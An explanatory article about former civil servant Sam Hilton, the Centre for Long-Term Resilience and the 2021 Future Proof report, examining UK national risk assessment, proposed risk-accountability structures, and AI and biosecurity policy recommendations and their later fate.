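# Sam Hilton, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and UK policy on extreme risks

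## Hilton, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the meaning of extreme risk

Sam Hilton is a former British civil servant who has worked since 2019 on how the UK government prepares for disasters and, for part of that time, on which new charities are worth starting. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises governments on "extreme risks", including engineered pandemics and failures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both were involved in *Future Proof*, a set of proposals to the UK government that Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021) published on 2 June 2021. Hilton contributed to its chapter on risk management. He and CLTR wanted many of the same changes in central government, but they meant different things by "extreme risk", and the difference affects what would count as success.

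### Hilton's career

Hilton spent five years as a civil service policy adviser. According to his biography at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge University, he led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy. In the Treasury's Financial Stability team he pulled together the 2016 amendments to the Banking Reform Act. Both jobs concerned rare and very expensive accidents, the subject of his later policy work. Outside government he founded and ran the London group of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.

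In late 2018 Hilton and Caroline Baylon, a specialist in foresight and cybersecurity, agreed to run the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. An APPG is a group of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a particular topic. *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) explains that these groups have formal recognition but no formal powers or funding, so charities or companies pay for many of the more active ones. Cambridge students had set this one up in October 2017, with CSER's support, to counter political short-termism. From March 2019 Hilton did most of the secretariat's work, and by 2020 he was working four days a week at a salary of £35,000 a year pro rata. The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two grant-makers with ties to effective altruism. He also wrote on risk management as a research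 affiliate at CSER.

In December 2025, Hilton wrote in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* that he had tried and failed to raise funds for more policy research, and that he cut his APPG work to one day a week when he was offered another job in February 2021. The retrospective does not name the employer. By early 2022 he was Research Director at Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that researches ideas for new charities and trains people to found them. His biographies do not give a start date for that post, so it is unclear whether it was the job he took in February 2021.

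Hilton described his policy aims on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Sam Hilton on Charity Entrepreneurship, Exploratory Altruism, and Longtermist Policy*. He wanted the UK to become a world leader in resilience to extreme risks within ten years and to champion the subject abroad. He also had the much vaguer goal of making long-term thinking a settled part of UK policymaking. Part of his case was that if he had to rank the biggest risks of the century, unknown risks would come top by a significant margin. On that view, plans for the dangers known today cannot replace a government's general ability to spot danger.

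His later roles are harder to date. The APPG for Future Generations' undated page *About the Secretariat* lists him and Baylon as co-directors of the Centre for Policy Foresight, the think tank that provides the secretariat. He writes as weeatquince on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. His posts there include Charity Entrepreneurship's research up to April 2024, by which time the organisation had renamed itself Ambitious Impact. In the December 2025 retrospective he wrote that he had fully left the APPG and would focus on his "next career steps", which he did not specify.

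### The think tank and Hilton's tie to it

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther left senior government jobs in November 2019 to found CLTR, according to Prospect's 2022 profile of Dannreuther, *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks*. Mercer, a lawyer by training, had been Head of External Affairs at the Department for International Development, according to his CSER profile. Dannreuther's CSER profile lists work in seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others. The timing was lucky for CLTR because Covid-19 reached Britain soon afterwards. Dannreuther told Prospect that before the pandemic people often knew little about the topics CLTR works on.

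The founders first called the organisation Alpenglow. In April 2021 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave it $100,000. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), the fund's managers thought the founders had made good connections with researchers and policymakers and were only beginning to see concrete results. Their main worry was that research on the long-run future might not produce enough specific policy recommendations for CLTR to take into government. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported Hilton's secretariat, gave CLTR much more, over $2.8 million by June 2022 according to CLTR's profile on the EA Forum. CLTR's 2022 annual report also records more than £1 million from a private foundation.

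The founders were CLTR's whole team for its first two years. Its first hires were Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, and Gabriella Overödder, who took charge of operations, as CLTR reported in *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*. Whittlestone was to start in March 2022, and the founders planned a team of six by that summer. CLTR works on AI, biosecurity and risk management. It uses "risk management" to mean how governments identify, assess and reduce extreme risks of every kind.

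The job Hilton took in February 2021 cannot have been an ordinary staff post at CLTR, because CLTR had not yet hired anyone. *Future Proof* lists him as a section contributor under his CSER affiliation, and Brian and Hilton count the report among the work that members of the secretariat did in a personal capacity. CSER's announcement credits the report to "CSER Research Affiliates at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience", among others. Hilton was also a CSER research affiliate, but this phrase refers to Mercer and Dannreuther, who were at CLTR.

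His contact with the think tank went beyond one chapter. The APPG secretariat gave CLTR policy advice and introductions, and the group held a launch event for *Future Proof*. Brian and Hilton wrote that the policy ideas developed for the report had "formed the basis of much of the CLTR campaigning on improved resilience". This is a large claim from Hilton's side, made in a document meant partly to show funders what their money had done. Other contributors had a more formal connection to CLTR. Cassidy Nelson, who worked on the biosecurity chapter, sat on its board, and Whittlestone later joined its staff. The evidence supports calling Hilton an outside collaborator and adviser.

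### What kind of document *Future Proof* is

Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther were the lead authors. Toby Ord was a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and had written *The Precipice*, in which he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Eight other people contributed. Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett, all at Ord's institute, covered biosecurity, and Hilton worked on risk management. The other four were Haydn Belfield, Jade Leung, Markus Anderljung and Whittlestone.

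Ord and colleagues wrote as the government was coming out of the worst of the pandemic and approaching a Comprehensive Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. So they proposed only actions for the next twelve months and gave costs where they could. They did not give climate change or nuclear security its own chapter, reasoning that policymakers already focused far more on those dangers than on biosecurity or AI.

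Each policy area also has a colour showing how much attention it already received. Green means that the government focused on it extensively, amber that there was some limited focus, and red that policymakers almost entirely neglected it. The ratings are comparative and rest on the authors' judgement.

| Policy area | Government attention | Recommendations | Cost of those with a price |
|---|---|---|---|
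| Biosecurity | Amber/red | 4 | £2 million a year, plus £3 million once |
| AI | Amber | 5 | £2.3 million a year |
| Risk management | Amber | 6 | £14.1 million a year |
| Research funding | Green/amber | 4 | £35 million a year |

Ten of the nineteen recommendations are priced, totalling £53.4 million a year plus the single payment of £3 million. About two-thirds of the annual sum is for free computing power for AI safety research and other socially beneficial uses. The largest item in Hilton's area is £8.3 million a year for better assessment and ownership of extreme risks, including a Chief Risk Officer, a senior official answerable for risk management across government. The full cost would be higher, because the unpriced recommendations include further spending on AI safety and biosecurity research.

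Ord and colleagues compared costs of this order with the cost of Covid-19, which they put at over £300 billion for 2020 alone. That figure is the rise in the forecast government deficit between March and November 2020, so it measures damage to the public finances and leaves out the deaths. On that figure, the annual spending would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of another such loss by about 1 in 5,600. That is a small reduction, but achieving it depends on whether a new official or a new council changes what departments do, and no costing can establish that.

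### Two definitions of extreme risk

The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is an internal government document that compares the main risks facing the UK by likelihood and impact. The National Risk Register (NRR) is its published version. When Hilton wrote, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office team, produced both.

In February 2021 Hilton gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. He had earlier helped Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, campaign for the committee. Asked by the committee what he meant by "extreme risk", Hilton answered in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that such a risk could kill thousands of people, harm tens of thousands or cause significant long-lasting damage. His threshold for deaths is close to the highest one in the NSRA, in which officials scored impact from 1 to 5 and put everything above 1,000 deaths in the top category.

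*Future Proof*, published four months later, used a far higher threshold. Ord and colleagues defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach, including both global catastrophic risks and existential risks. A global catastrophic risk could kill large numbers of people worldwide, or destroy much that they value. As a rough guide, they cited research papers that put the threshold at the loss of at least 10% of humanity. An existential risk could end humanity early or permanently and drastically destroy its potential. A tenth of humanity in 2021 was nearly 800 million people. If deaths were proportional to each country's population, more than six million people would die in Britain, thousands of times the minimum in Hilton's definition.

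Covid-19 easily passes Hilton's test. The UK had already lost more than 100,000 people, and he calculated that if the NSRA's scale continued past 5 in the same pattern, the pandemic would score 7 or 8. It clearly fails the 10% test, since even high estimates of deaths worldwide are below 1% of humanity. Yet Ord and colleagues wrote of preparing for "the next extreme risk event", as though the pandemic had been one, and Dannreuther told Prospect that it had given many more people personal experience of an extreme risk.

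There are two ways to make this consistent. First, the definition concerns what a threat *could* do, and some future pandemic could be bad enough even if Covid-19 was not. Second, the 10% figure is only a guide, and the definition's own wording, "significant loss of life or value across the world", describes Covid-19 well enough. But if that looser wording decides what qualifies, it is not obvious how small a disaster could be and still count.

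Suppose a tidal surge breaks through the defences on England's east coast, kills several hundred people, injures tens of thousands and leaves towns unusable for years. By Hilton's definition, either the injuries or the lasting damage would make this flood extreme, though the deaths alone would not. It would not qualify under Ord and colleagues' definition, because it has no global reach and they distinguish extreme risks from more regular events such as floods, earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Hilton used flooding as his example of good government planning, praising the Thames Estuary 2100 plan because it can adapt to different rates of sea level rise.

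Under Hilton's definition, a government would prepare for disasters a country can expect within a working lifetime, such as pandemics, tidal surges and financial crises. He counted two events in two decades that exceeded the top of the official scale, Covid-19 and the 2008 crash. Much of the work would consist of flexible plans, stockpiles and trained staff, and ministers could judge it by how the country coped with the next disaster. The drawback is that a department could report progress on extreme risks by improving its flood plans while doing nothing about engineered pathogens.

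Most of those hazards do not meet the 10% threshold. The few that do are chiefly engineered pandemics, AI systems whose aims diverge from human ones, and nuclear war, all of which could do harm on a global scale. Prevention matters more for these risks because an existential catastrophe allows no meaningful recovery. It is also harder to win support for prevention in government. Some civil servants told Hilton that decision-makers would not engage unless officials could point to a concrete and imminent risk, which is difficult when the event has no precedent.

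The disagreement matters least in the chapter Hilton contributed to. A sounder national risk assessment, or an official who checks that departments have plans, would help with both a tidal surge and an engineered pandemic, which is presumably why he could work on a report whose threshold was so far above his own. CLTR now uses the term more loosely. It still defines extreme risks on its website as high-impact threats with global reach, but gives no figure there. Its examples include AI-driven threats to democracies and major accidents from AI in critical national infrastructure, either of which could be very serious without killing anything like a tenth of humanity.

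## Risk assessment and accountability: what Hilton found wrong and what he proposed

Hilton's criticism of how the government handled risk comes mainly from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Risk management in the UK* (2020), which he wrote with Baylon. They drew on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants, talked to academic and industry experts, and compared British practice with that of private firms and other governments. They concluded that officials assessed some of the most serious risks badly, and that nobody checked whether departments had adequate plans for the risks that officials did identify. Hilton reused most of this material in his evidence to the Lords, and the same diagnosis appears in *Future Proof*.

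### The evidence from Covid-19

The 2017 NRR stated that an emerging infectious disease could cause "up to 100 fatalities". By February 2021 Covid-19 had killed more than a thousand times that number in the UK. Officials had focused on pandemic influenza, and even their plans for that were narrow. Hilton found that the Department of Health's 2011 influenza strategy covered isolating the ill and possible school closures but did not discuss lockdowns. He took no position on whether lockdowns worked, but argued that a flexible plan would have discussed them. The department also did not revise the strategy after its own 2014 review of the evidence on restricting gatherings.

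Hilton, Ord and Belfield had made a harsher version of the case in July 2020, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute's *Written Evidence* to a parliamentary committee. They pointed out that the government had relied on just-in-time contracts for protective equipment, which were bound to fail when every country was ordering at once. They said the NSRA process was not "fit for purpose" and had inevitably produced the 100-death estimate. Seven months later Hilton called the British process very good compared with other countries', but listed nearly the same faults.

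Most of the interviews took place before the pandemic, so the civil servants were not complaining about short-term thinking with hindsight. But Hilton and Baylon chose to study pandemic planning in depth after it had visibly failed. The NSRA covered about 130 risks, and neither one very bad estimate nor twelve interviews can establish how often the process went wrong, although the estimate does show that it could.

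### Risks that officials left out

In 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat cut the NSRA's forward look from five years to two. Hilton objected that the shorter period excludes dangers that are very unlikely now but will become likely later, as is usual with new technologies. He gave the example of disinformation, which officials added to the NRR only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G phone infrastructure.

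Roger Hargreaves, who had been the secretariat's director for six weeks, defended the shorter period in the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020). He argued that officials can describe a risk more precisely over two years, and that two years is usually long enough to improve the response to an emergency. Other parts of government handled slow problems such as climate change. Lord Rees replied that protective clothing keeps for ten years or more. If a pandemic has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance is about 10% over two years but about 40% over the ten-year life of the stock. Hargreaves answered that departments were free to plan further ahead and did so for floods. This is true, but a department that wants to save money can use the shorter period as a reason not to.

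Officials also left out any scenario with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 200 people, and a collapse of the world's food supply has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people in Britain. The collapse would kill an average of 50 people a year and the accident two, but the assessment would include only the accident. Hilton's own example was a supervolcano that stops food production worldwide, which he put at about 1 in 100,000 a year. He thought the government could prepare for it cheaply by stockpiling mushroom spores and bacteria that can turn wood into food.

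He also called the cut-off inconsistent with nuclear safety rules, which require a power station to keep any one person's risk of death below 1 in 100,000 a year. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an event with a probability below 1 in 100,000 cannot expose anyone to a higher risk than that, even if it kills the whole population. Each excluded risk would therefore pass the nuclear test on its own. A better argument is that an event that would kill millions justifies some preparation even when each person's risk is tiny.

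The sum relies on a speculative probability, and Hilton himself warned against putting much weight on those. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of something that has never happened. If the true figure for the food collapse were 1 in 20,000, the average would be 500 deaths a year, and if it were 1 in 2 million, it would be 5. The event would fall well inside the assessment at the first figure and far outside it at the second. This uncertainty undermines both the cut-off and any ranking of these risks by expected deaths. Hargreaves defended the cut-off as international best practice and said that the process was "not a scriptwriting meeting for a Hollywood disaster movie". He thought academics were better placed to consider some of the more extreme risks.

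Where officials did estimate likelihood, Hilton thought they relied too much on recent events. They added volcanic ash to the national assessment in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although an Icelandic eruption in the 1780s was well documented. For pandemics, they considered the 1918 influenza, SARS and Ebola, but not the nineteenth-century cholera pandemics or the plague.

Hilton blamed the Covid-19 failure on all these gaps together. Covid-19 is good evidence that officials relied too heavily on SARS and Ebola, but much weaker evidence against the two-year horizon and the likelihood cut-off. The two-year horizon did not yet exist in 2017, and officials did not consider a new disease too unlikely to list. According to the *white paper on risk assessment and risk planning* from ISRM, a professional institute for risk managers, they gave it 4 out of 5 for likelihood, the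 same as pandemic influenza. They misjudged how many people it would kill. They may have considered a deadlier version and dismissed it as too improbable, but Hilton did not show this.

### How officials scored the rest

On the NSRA's five-point impact scale, the upper limit for deaths rises fivefold with each level up to level 4, and level 5 has no upper limit. The table continues the pattern beyond the official scale.

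| Level | Deaths | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Official | |
| 2 | 9–40 | Official | |
| 3 | 41–200 | Official | The 2017 estimate for a new disease |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | Official | |
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | Officially everything above 1,000 | |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | Extension | |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | Extension | 100,000 deaths from Covid-19 |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | Extension | Covid-19 once deaths passed 125,000 |

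If this pattern continued, the death of everyone in Britain would be level 11, but the official scale gives it the same score as a disaster that kills 1,001 people. The economic scale has the same fault. It rises tenfold at each level but stops at £10 billion. The 2008 financial crisis, which Hilton estimated cost over £1 trillion, would be level 7 if the scale continued.

Hilton acknowledged that the cap did not remove these risks from the assessment, and officials had warned against reading too much into the scores. The foreword to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) told users to concentrate on planning rather than on a risk's position on the matrix. But people did use the assessment to compare risks. Hargreaves told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that departments cited it when they asked the Treasury for money, and that it helped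 the Treasury weigh one department's risks against another's. The cap seriously limited the assessment's value for such comparisons because the scale could not distinguish a thousand deaths from a million.

The score also depends on which version of a disaster officials choose. According to a method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the secretariat asked departments for a reasonable worst-case scenario, a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, so that officials would not compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

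Hilton objected that "reasonable" had come to include what the government could afford to prepare for. He quoted the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that the worst case for influenza was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those it infected. Planners thought this "almost unpreparable for" and used the 1918 pandemic instead, partly because of cost. The 1918 scenario may be a sensible basis for a hospital plan, but it is a bad measure of the risk because a minister who reads it cannot know that advisers considered a much worse one and set it aside.

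He also found that the worst case for a financial crisis in the 2020 NRR seemed to be a tenth as likely as in other government estimates, and 10,000 times less costly. Those estimates implied a loss of about £1.2 trillion, so the loss in the NRR's scenario would be about £120 million. The two sets of officials were probably not describing the same event.

Hilton and Baylon suggested replacing the single scenario with two, as some companies do. One describes the damage if nobody had prepared, which allows a fair comparison between risks. The other describes the damage that would remain after all the planned measures, which shows how much harm ministers have decided to accept.

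### Vulnerability assessment

Where a risk's probability cannot be known, Hilton proposed a vulnerability assessment, in which officials rate how much damage an event could do and how badly prepared the country is for it. They can discover that hospitals have fuel for only a few days without knowing whether a severe solar storm comes once in a hundred years or once in a thousand, and without choosing a time horizon. Ord and colleagues wanted the rating to cover the strength of existing defences and crisis management, the extent to which the threat comes from outside, and how fast it would develop.

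The government already did something like this for terrorism and other deliberate threats. Another method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how a security agency, the Centre for the Protection of Critical National Infrastructure, agreed vulnerability scores for most of these threats. Extending this practice to accidents and natural hazards would have been a smaller change than adopting one from the private sector.

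But vulnerability cannot entirely replace likelihood. Britain has no defence against the explosion of a nearby star, but the chance of one is too small to make it a priority. In July 2020 Hilton, Ord and Belfield wrote that it was unclear how well the method would work for a whole country, a doubt that Hilton's later evidence omits. The version in *Future Proof* is more defensible because officials would rate both vulnerability and likelihood. They could then use rough probabilities to rule out the exploding star, and use vulnerability to help decide between risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate precisely.

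### Three lines of defence

Hilton found that the secretariat helped departments to understand their risks, but that no central body made sure their plans were adequate or had a pool of experts to help write them. This is the best-supported part of his diagnosis, because Hargreaves, the official in charge, largely agreed. He told the committee that his staff did not carry out "some formal audit process" and described their approach as "carrot rather than stick", although they did press departments over the most serious risks.

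As a remedy, Hilton proposed the three lines of defence, a model common in large companies. Managers throughout the business are responsible for the risks in their area. A Chief Risk Officer on the board sets the rules and checks that managers follow them. Auditors who report to the board check whether the whole arrangement works.

Hilton, Ord and Belfield called for a Chief Risk Officer in July 2020, and Hilton and Baylon repeated the call that November. Ord designed the detailed scheme for government. In January 2021 he gave the Lords committee a costed plan, *Three lines of defence*, with a Deputy National Security Adviser in the central role. Later that year Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, gave the role to a Chief Risk Officer instead and reprinted parts of Hilton and Baylon's paper as the case for reform. *Future Proof* uses this later version.

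Departments would have eight Risk Ownership Units in total, each with two to six officials, at a combined cost of £2.08 million a year. The Chief Risk Officer would run an Office of Risk Management, which would cost £1 million and ideally be an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat. A National Extreme Risks Institute, independent of government and accountable to Parliament, would audit and advise at a cost of £1.02 million. The scheme would need 48 people, according to Ord's staffing tables.

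Together these bodies cost about £4.1 million, half of the £8.3 million in *Future Proof*. The other half is a fund for the Chief Risk Officer to spend on first improvements. Ord based the fund's size on a list of proposals that includes tracking AI progress, at £570,000, and a "red team" to find weaknesses in government plans, at £788,000. *Future Proof* also lists both separately, at almost the same amounts. Some of the money therefore appears to be counted twice, and the whole package may cost up to £4 million a year less than the total of its separately listed items.

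A failure of the electrical grid is a good test of how the lines would work together. A solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack could cause a long blackout that would also stop water treatment, communications and fuel distribution.

The first line would be a two-person Electrical Grid Risk Unit, probably in the business and energy department, costing £182,000 a year. It would first work out what would make the grid more resilient. The minister would remain answerable for the result. The unit's plan might, for example, rely on engineers restoring power within three days.

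In the second line, the Chief Risk Officer would have formally assigned the risk to that minister and would then check the plan. The vulnerability assessment would cover what happens to water and hospitals if an outage lasts three weeks instead of three days. In Ord's staffing plan, the official who handles this covers both the grid and international work, so the check would depend heavily on outside advice.

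The Institute's grid expert would provide some of that advice from the third line. The expert would test the three-day assumption independently and could recommend changes such as larger fuel reserves. The Chief Risk Officer would then be responsible for getting the recommendation carried out.

The scheme is least convincing at this last step. Reserves cost money, and the minister may prefer to spend it on something voters will notice. Ord and colleagues would give the Chief Risk Officer power to hold ministers to account, but they did not say what the officer could do if a minister refused. Ord's answer was to give the officer seniority, strong backing from the Cabinet Secretary (the head of the civil service) and a second reporting line to an oversight committee, but these would help only while the government of the day wanted them to.

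Ord and colleagues also suggested that the Institute's head might chair the oversight committee, which would weaken the separation the model is supposed to create. The head would supervise the Chief Risk Officer while the Institute advised that officer and audited the results. Their other suggestion, that a parliamentarian chair the committee, avoids this conflict.

### Objections to the diagnosis and the remedy

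The civil servants whom Hilton and Baylon interviewed thought the 2017 estimate was justifiable given the evidence available at the time. Hargreaves told the committee that there had been "absolute consensus" on influenza as the pandemic to plan for, and that no significant minority had warned about coronaviruses. Earlier outbreaks of diseases such as SARS had died out quickly, and officials expected the next one to do the same.

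Hilton replied that published warnings did exist. In 2016 the World Economic Forum described a SARS-like disease that could kill tens of millions of people, and in 2017 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity concerned with catastrophic risks, considered a similar scenario. A worst case only has to be plausible, and by that standard 100 deaths was far too low, even though these reports do not prove that officials should have expected such a disease.

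Hargreaves's account also supports a related criticism, that the official categories left no room for an uncontainable disease other than influenza. He said that Covid-19 had fallen between two of them, pandemic influenza and deadly outbreaks that stay small. Hilton, Ord and Belfield had proposed sorting diseases by how well governments can contain them and what share of infected people they kill, which would have made room for such a disease.

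In the government's defence, Britain also did well by international standards. Hargreaves called its risk assessment a "gold standard" that other countries copied, and the 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hilton accepted both but replied that governments in general prepare badly for disasters, and the same index found significant weaknesses in every country. A high rank among poorly prepared countries offers little reassurance, and Britain's losses within two years of the index suggest that it measured the wrong things or weighted them wrongly.

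One criticism of the remedy is that new risk units and a new central office could become a silo, where specialists write plans that the rest of government ignores. Ord and colleagues raised this problem themselves and replied that the main difficulty was a lack of clear accountability, more than a lack of coordination. When nobody is responsible for risk as a whole, urgent business always pushes it aside. They also insisted that the units belong fully to their departments. But some units would have only two people, and a department could easily hand extreme risks to such a unit and then forget about them.

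In July 2022 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, proposed a less drastic design in *Managing extreme risks*. The report, based on separate interviews and a discussion with officials and experts, also recommends a modified form of the three lines. It would make each department's most senior civil servant explicitly responsible for contingency planning, strengthen the existing Cabinet Office unit and put a powerful minister in charge of a new cabinet committee. Having that minister in charge would partly solve the problem of the reluctant minister, because a senior colleague has more leverage over a minister than an official does.

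The National Audit Office, which already audits departments on behalf of Parliament, would be a cheaper choice for the third line. Ord and colleagues objected that it would lack expertise in extreme risks. But its report *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) shows that it can examine the subject, though it did so only after the disaster.

The office could also hire experts. Only six of the Institute's thirteen planned staff are subject experts, and on Ord's figures they would cost about £474,000 a year, less than half of the Institute's budget. A separate institute is easier to justify if it does work that an auditor normally wouldn't, above all looking for dangers that no department is yet responsible for. An auditor can check the business department's plan for a blackout, but it has nothing to check when no minister has accepted that the risk exists.

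## AI and biosecurity: the proposals and what became of them

People other than Hilton wrote the AI and biosecurity chapters of *Future Proof*. Whittlestone, Leung and Anderljung contributed to the AI chapter, and Belfield to a separate one on research funding. Hilton worked out his own ideas about AI policy in 2019 and published them on the EA Forum. They overlap with the proposals in *Future Proof*, but *Future Proof* does not propose an independent regulator for AI, the idea he still held most strongly in 2022.

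### What *Future Proof* proposed on AI

Ord and colleagues divided the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and slower structural harms, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies. They thought even the systems of 2021 could contribute to an extreme risk. In their view, policymakers often talked about bias and transparency but spent very little on the wider range of risks that worried safety researchers.

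Two of the proposals would help officials understand AI. For £600,000 a year, a new or existing body would measure AI progress, so that regulation did not always lag behind. For £1.5 million a year, the government would place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service, as the TechCongress scheme does in the United States. Departments would also create specialist posts to check the safety of AI in areas such as policing, finance and infrastructure.

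Ord and colleagues also wanted the Ministry of Defence to commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. They argued that automation makes an accidental launch more likely and that its benefits are too small to justify the risk. This commitment goes further than a US commission's recommended pledge that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Under that pledge, an AI system could still mistake a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a prime minister with ten minutes to respond could make the decision on the basis of that error.

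Ord and colleagues also criticised the ministry's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covered only systems that could understand "higher-level intent" and choose a course of action without human oversight. They called this almost human-level intelligence and said nothing in development would qualify. Under that definition, a drone that selects its own targets might not count, and Britain could support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving anything up. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord assigned both the definition and the nuclear commitment to a proposed risk unit in the ministry.

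For £200,000 a year, the government would also stress-test its computer and AI systems from development until retirement, partly by paying friendly hackers to attack them. Ord and colleagues stressed that testers need an incentive to report problems, because people often have reasons to play them down. The budget looks far too small for the task, since it is only slightly more than the cost of the two-person electrical grid unit in Ord's staffing plan.

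The most expensive proposal was £35 million a year for free or subsidised computing. AI research increasingly needed more computing power than universities could afford, and Ord and colleagues thought this pushed researchers towards short-term aims. The money would support safety research and audits of commercial systems, but also medical research and free alternatives to commercial AI models. They asked separately for more funding for technical safety research, including work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend.

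### Hilton's case for better institutions

In *AI & Policy 1/3* (August 2019), Hilton asked whether anyone could know that a policy adopted today would affect transformative AI, meaning AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. He looked at how governments already plan for futures they cannot predict. The Climate Change Act sets carbon targets but lets later governments decide how to meet them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has regular review conferences. Such policies set out what should stay constant and give future decision-makers the information and incentives to decide the rest. Hilton could not yet say what a policy on transformative AI should keep constant, so he concluded that the priority was to build good institutions.

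He acknowledged that a narrow policy would probably have more effect if anyone could find the right one. But nobody knew how AI would develop, and lobbying for narrow policies could backfire. A minister who hears that AI will be powerful and hard to control may remember only that it will be powerful and join an arms race. Many decisions could wait because policymakers were not yet considering them, but national AI strategies were more urgent because governments were already writing them and later decisions would build on them.

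Hilton was "reasonably confident" that better institutions would help, though his only evidence was his own experience and a general impression that governance reforms in developing countries work when they suit the country. He also listed serious objections. Better decision-making might help a country pursue its own interests at the world's expense, or help a leader become a dictator. It might also slow down a careful country and let a careless one develop transformative AI first. In response, he proposed strengthening checks and balances rather than the state's power to do as it wishes. This guards against dictatorship much better than against a careless country developing AI first, because checks and balances would themselves slow the careful country down.

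He rated his confidence as medium and worried that he had reasoned his way to the field he knew best. None of the readers who commented tested the argument. One asked him to spell out an abbreviation. Another wanted to hear more about promoting long-term thinking in policy, and asked whether he had meant "qualitative" when he called his argument quantitative, since it contained no calculation.

Hilton's detailed proposals are in *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, notes from 2019 that he published in December 2022, annotated to show what he no longer believed. He had applied practices from civil nuclear safety, his old field, to AI. He said this fell short of proper policy research. The post drew no comments, according to weeatquince's list of posts.

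| Hilton's proposal in 2019 | His view in 2022 | Nearest proposal in *Future Proof* |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator for the technology industry and government | Still strongly in favour | A safety regulator for defence software only |
| More technical expertise in government | No change noted | Expert placements and specialist posts |
| Public funding for AI safety research | Very cautious | More safety funding and free computing |
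| Shared record of AI failures | Useful but not a priority | None |
| Security vetting and cyber protection for AI companies | Very cautious | None |
| Official recognition of the risk from transformative AI | Not needed explicitly | Ministers answerable for each extreme risk |

By 2022 Hilton feared that government money for AI could make systems more capable as well as safer, and he wanted any such funding to come with restrictions. His concern applies to the largest item in *Future Proof*, a computing fund that also pays for new open models and is therefore hard to restrict in this way.

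He modelled his regulator on the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which gets 97% of its funding from fees on the sites it oversees. It would set outcomes and let companies choose how to meet them. A driverless car company, for example, would have to show that its cars were safe rather than pass a particular test for recognising pedestrians. Inspectors would look at random samples of projects and code, and companies would need permission in advance only in extreme cases. The regulator would also handle minor matters, because small breaches help inspectors judge which companies are likely to have a serious accident. In 2022 Hilton imagined regulators who would do little most of the time but could "pull the plug" in an emergency.

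The nuclear comparison is weakest on safety assurance, where it matters most. Engineers understand fairly well how reactors fail, so an operator can make a detailed case that a site is safe. Ord and colleagues noted that traditional methods of assurance usually do not work for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. An outcome-based regulator would therefore have to block the most advanced systems or accept weak evidence. The emergency power is less affected by this problem, since an inspector can recognise a crisis without being able to certify that a system is safe.

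### AI policy after *Future Proof*

The government has since built up a lot of expertise on AI risk but has not created a regulator. A January 2026 briefing by the House of Lords Library describes two bodies set up in autumn 2023. The AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, develops ways to keep them under human control and funds alignment research. The Central AI Risk Function, inside the technology department, coordinates efforts to reduce AI risks.

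Together they closely match the proposal to track AI progress, and the institute's grants meet part of the request for safety research. They match the placement scheme less well, because it would have spread experts across Parliament and the departments that use AI rather than gathering them in one institute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now helps place specialists in government.

The briefing is about loss of human control over AI and does not cover public computing or most defence policy. It does not show whether ministers acted on the computing fund, the nuclear commitment, lifetime stress-testing or the definition of autonomous weapons. It does list a Lords committee's December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems and the government's reply, so Parliament at least examined the subject.

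Britain still had no AI-specific law in January 2026. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one large bill.

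It is hard to say how much of this *Future Proof* caused. The institute opened more than two years after it was published, during an international summit on AI safety that Britain hosted. In August 2023 Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), who included Whittlestone, published a joint briefing by CLTR and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute that proposed a framework for the government's approach to AI risk. The briefing shows that CLTR was trying to influence policy shortly before ministers acted, but not that they would have acted differently without CLTR's efforts.

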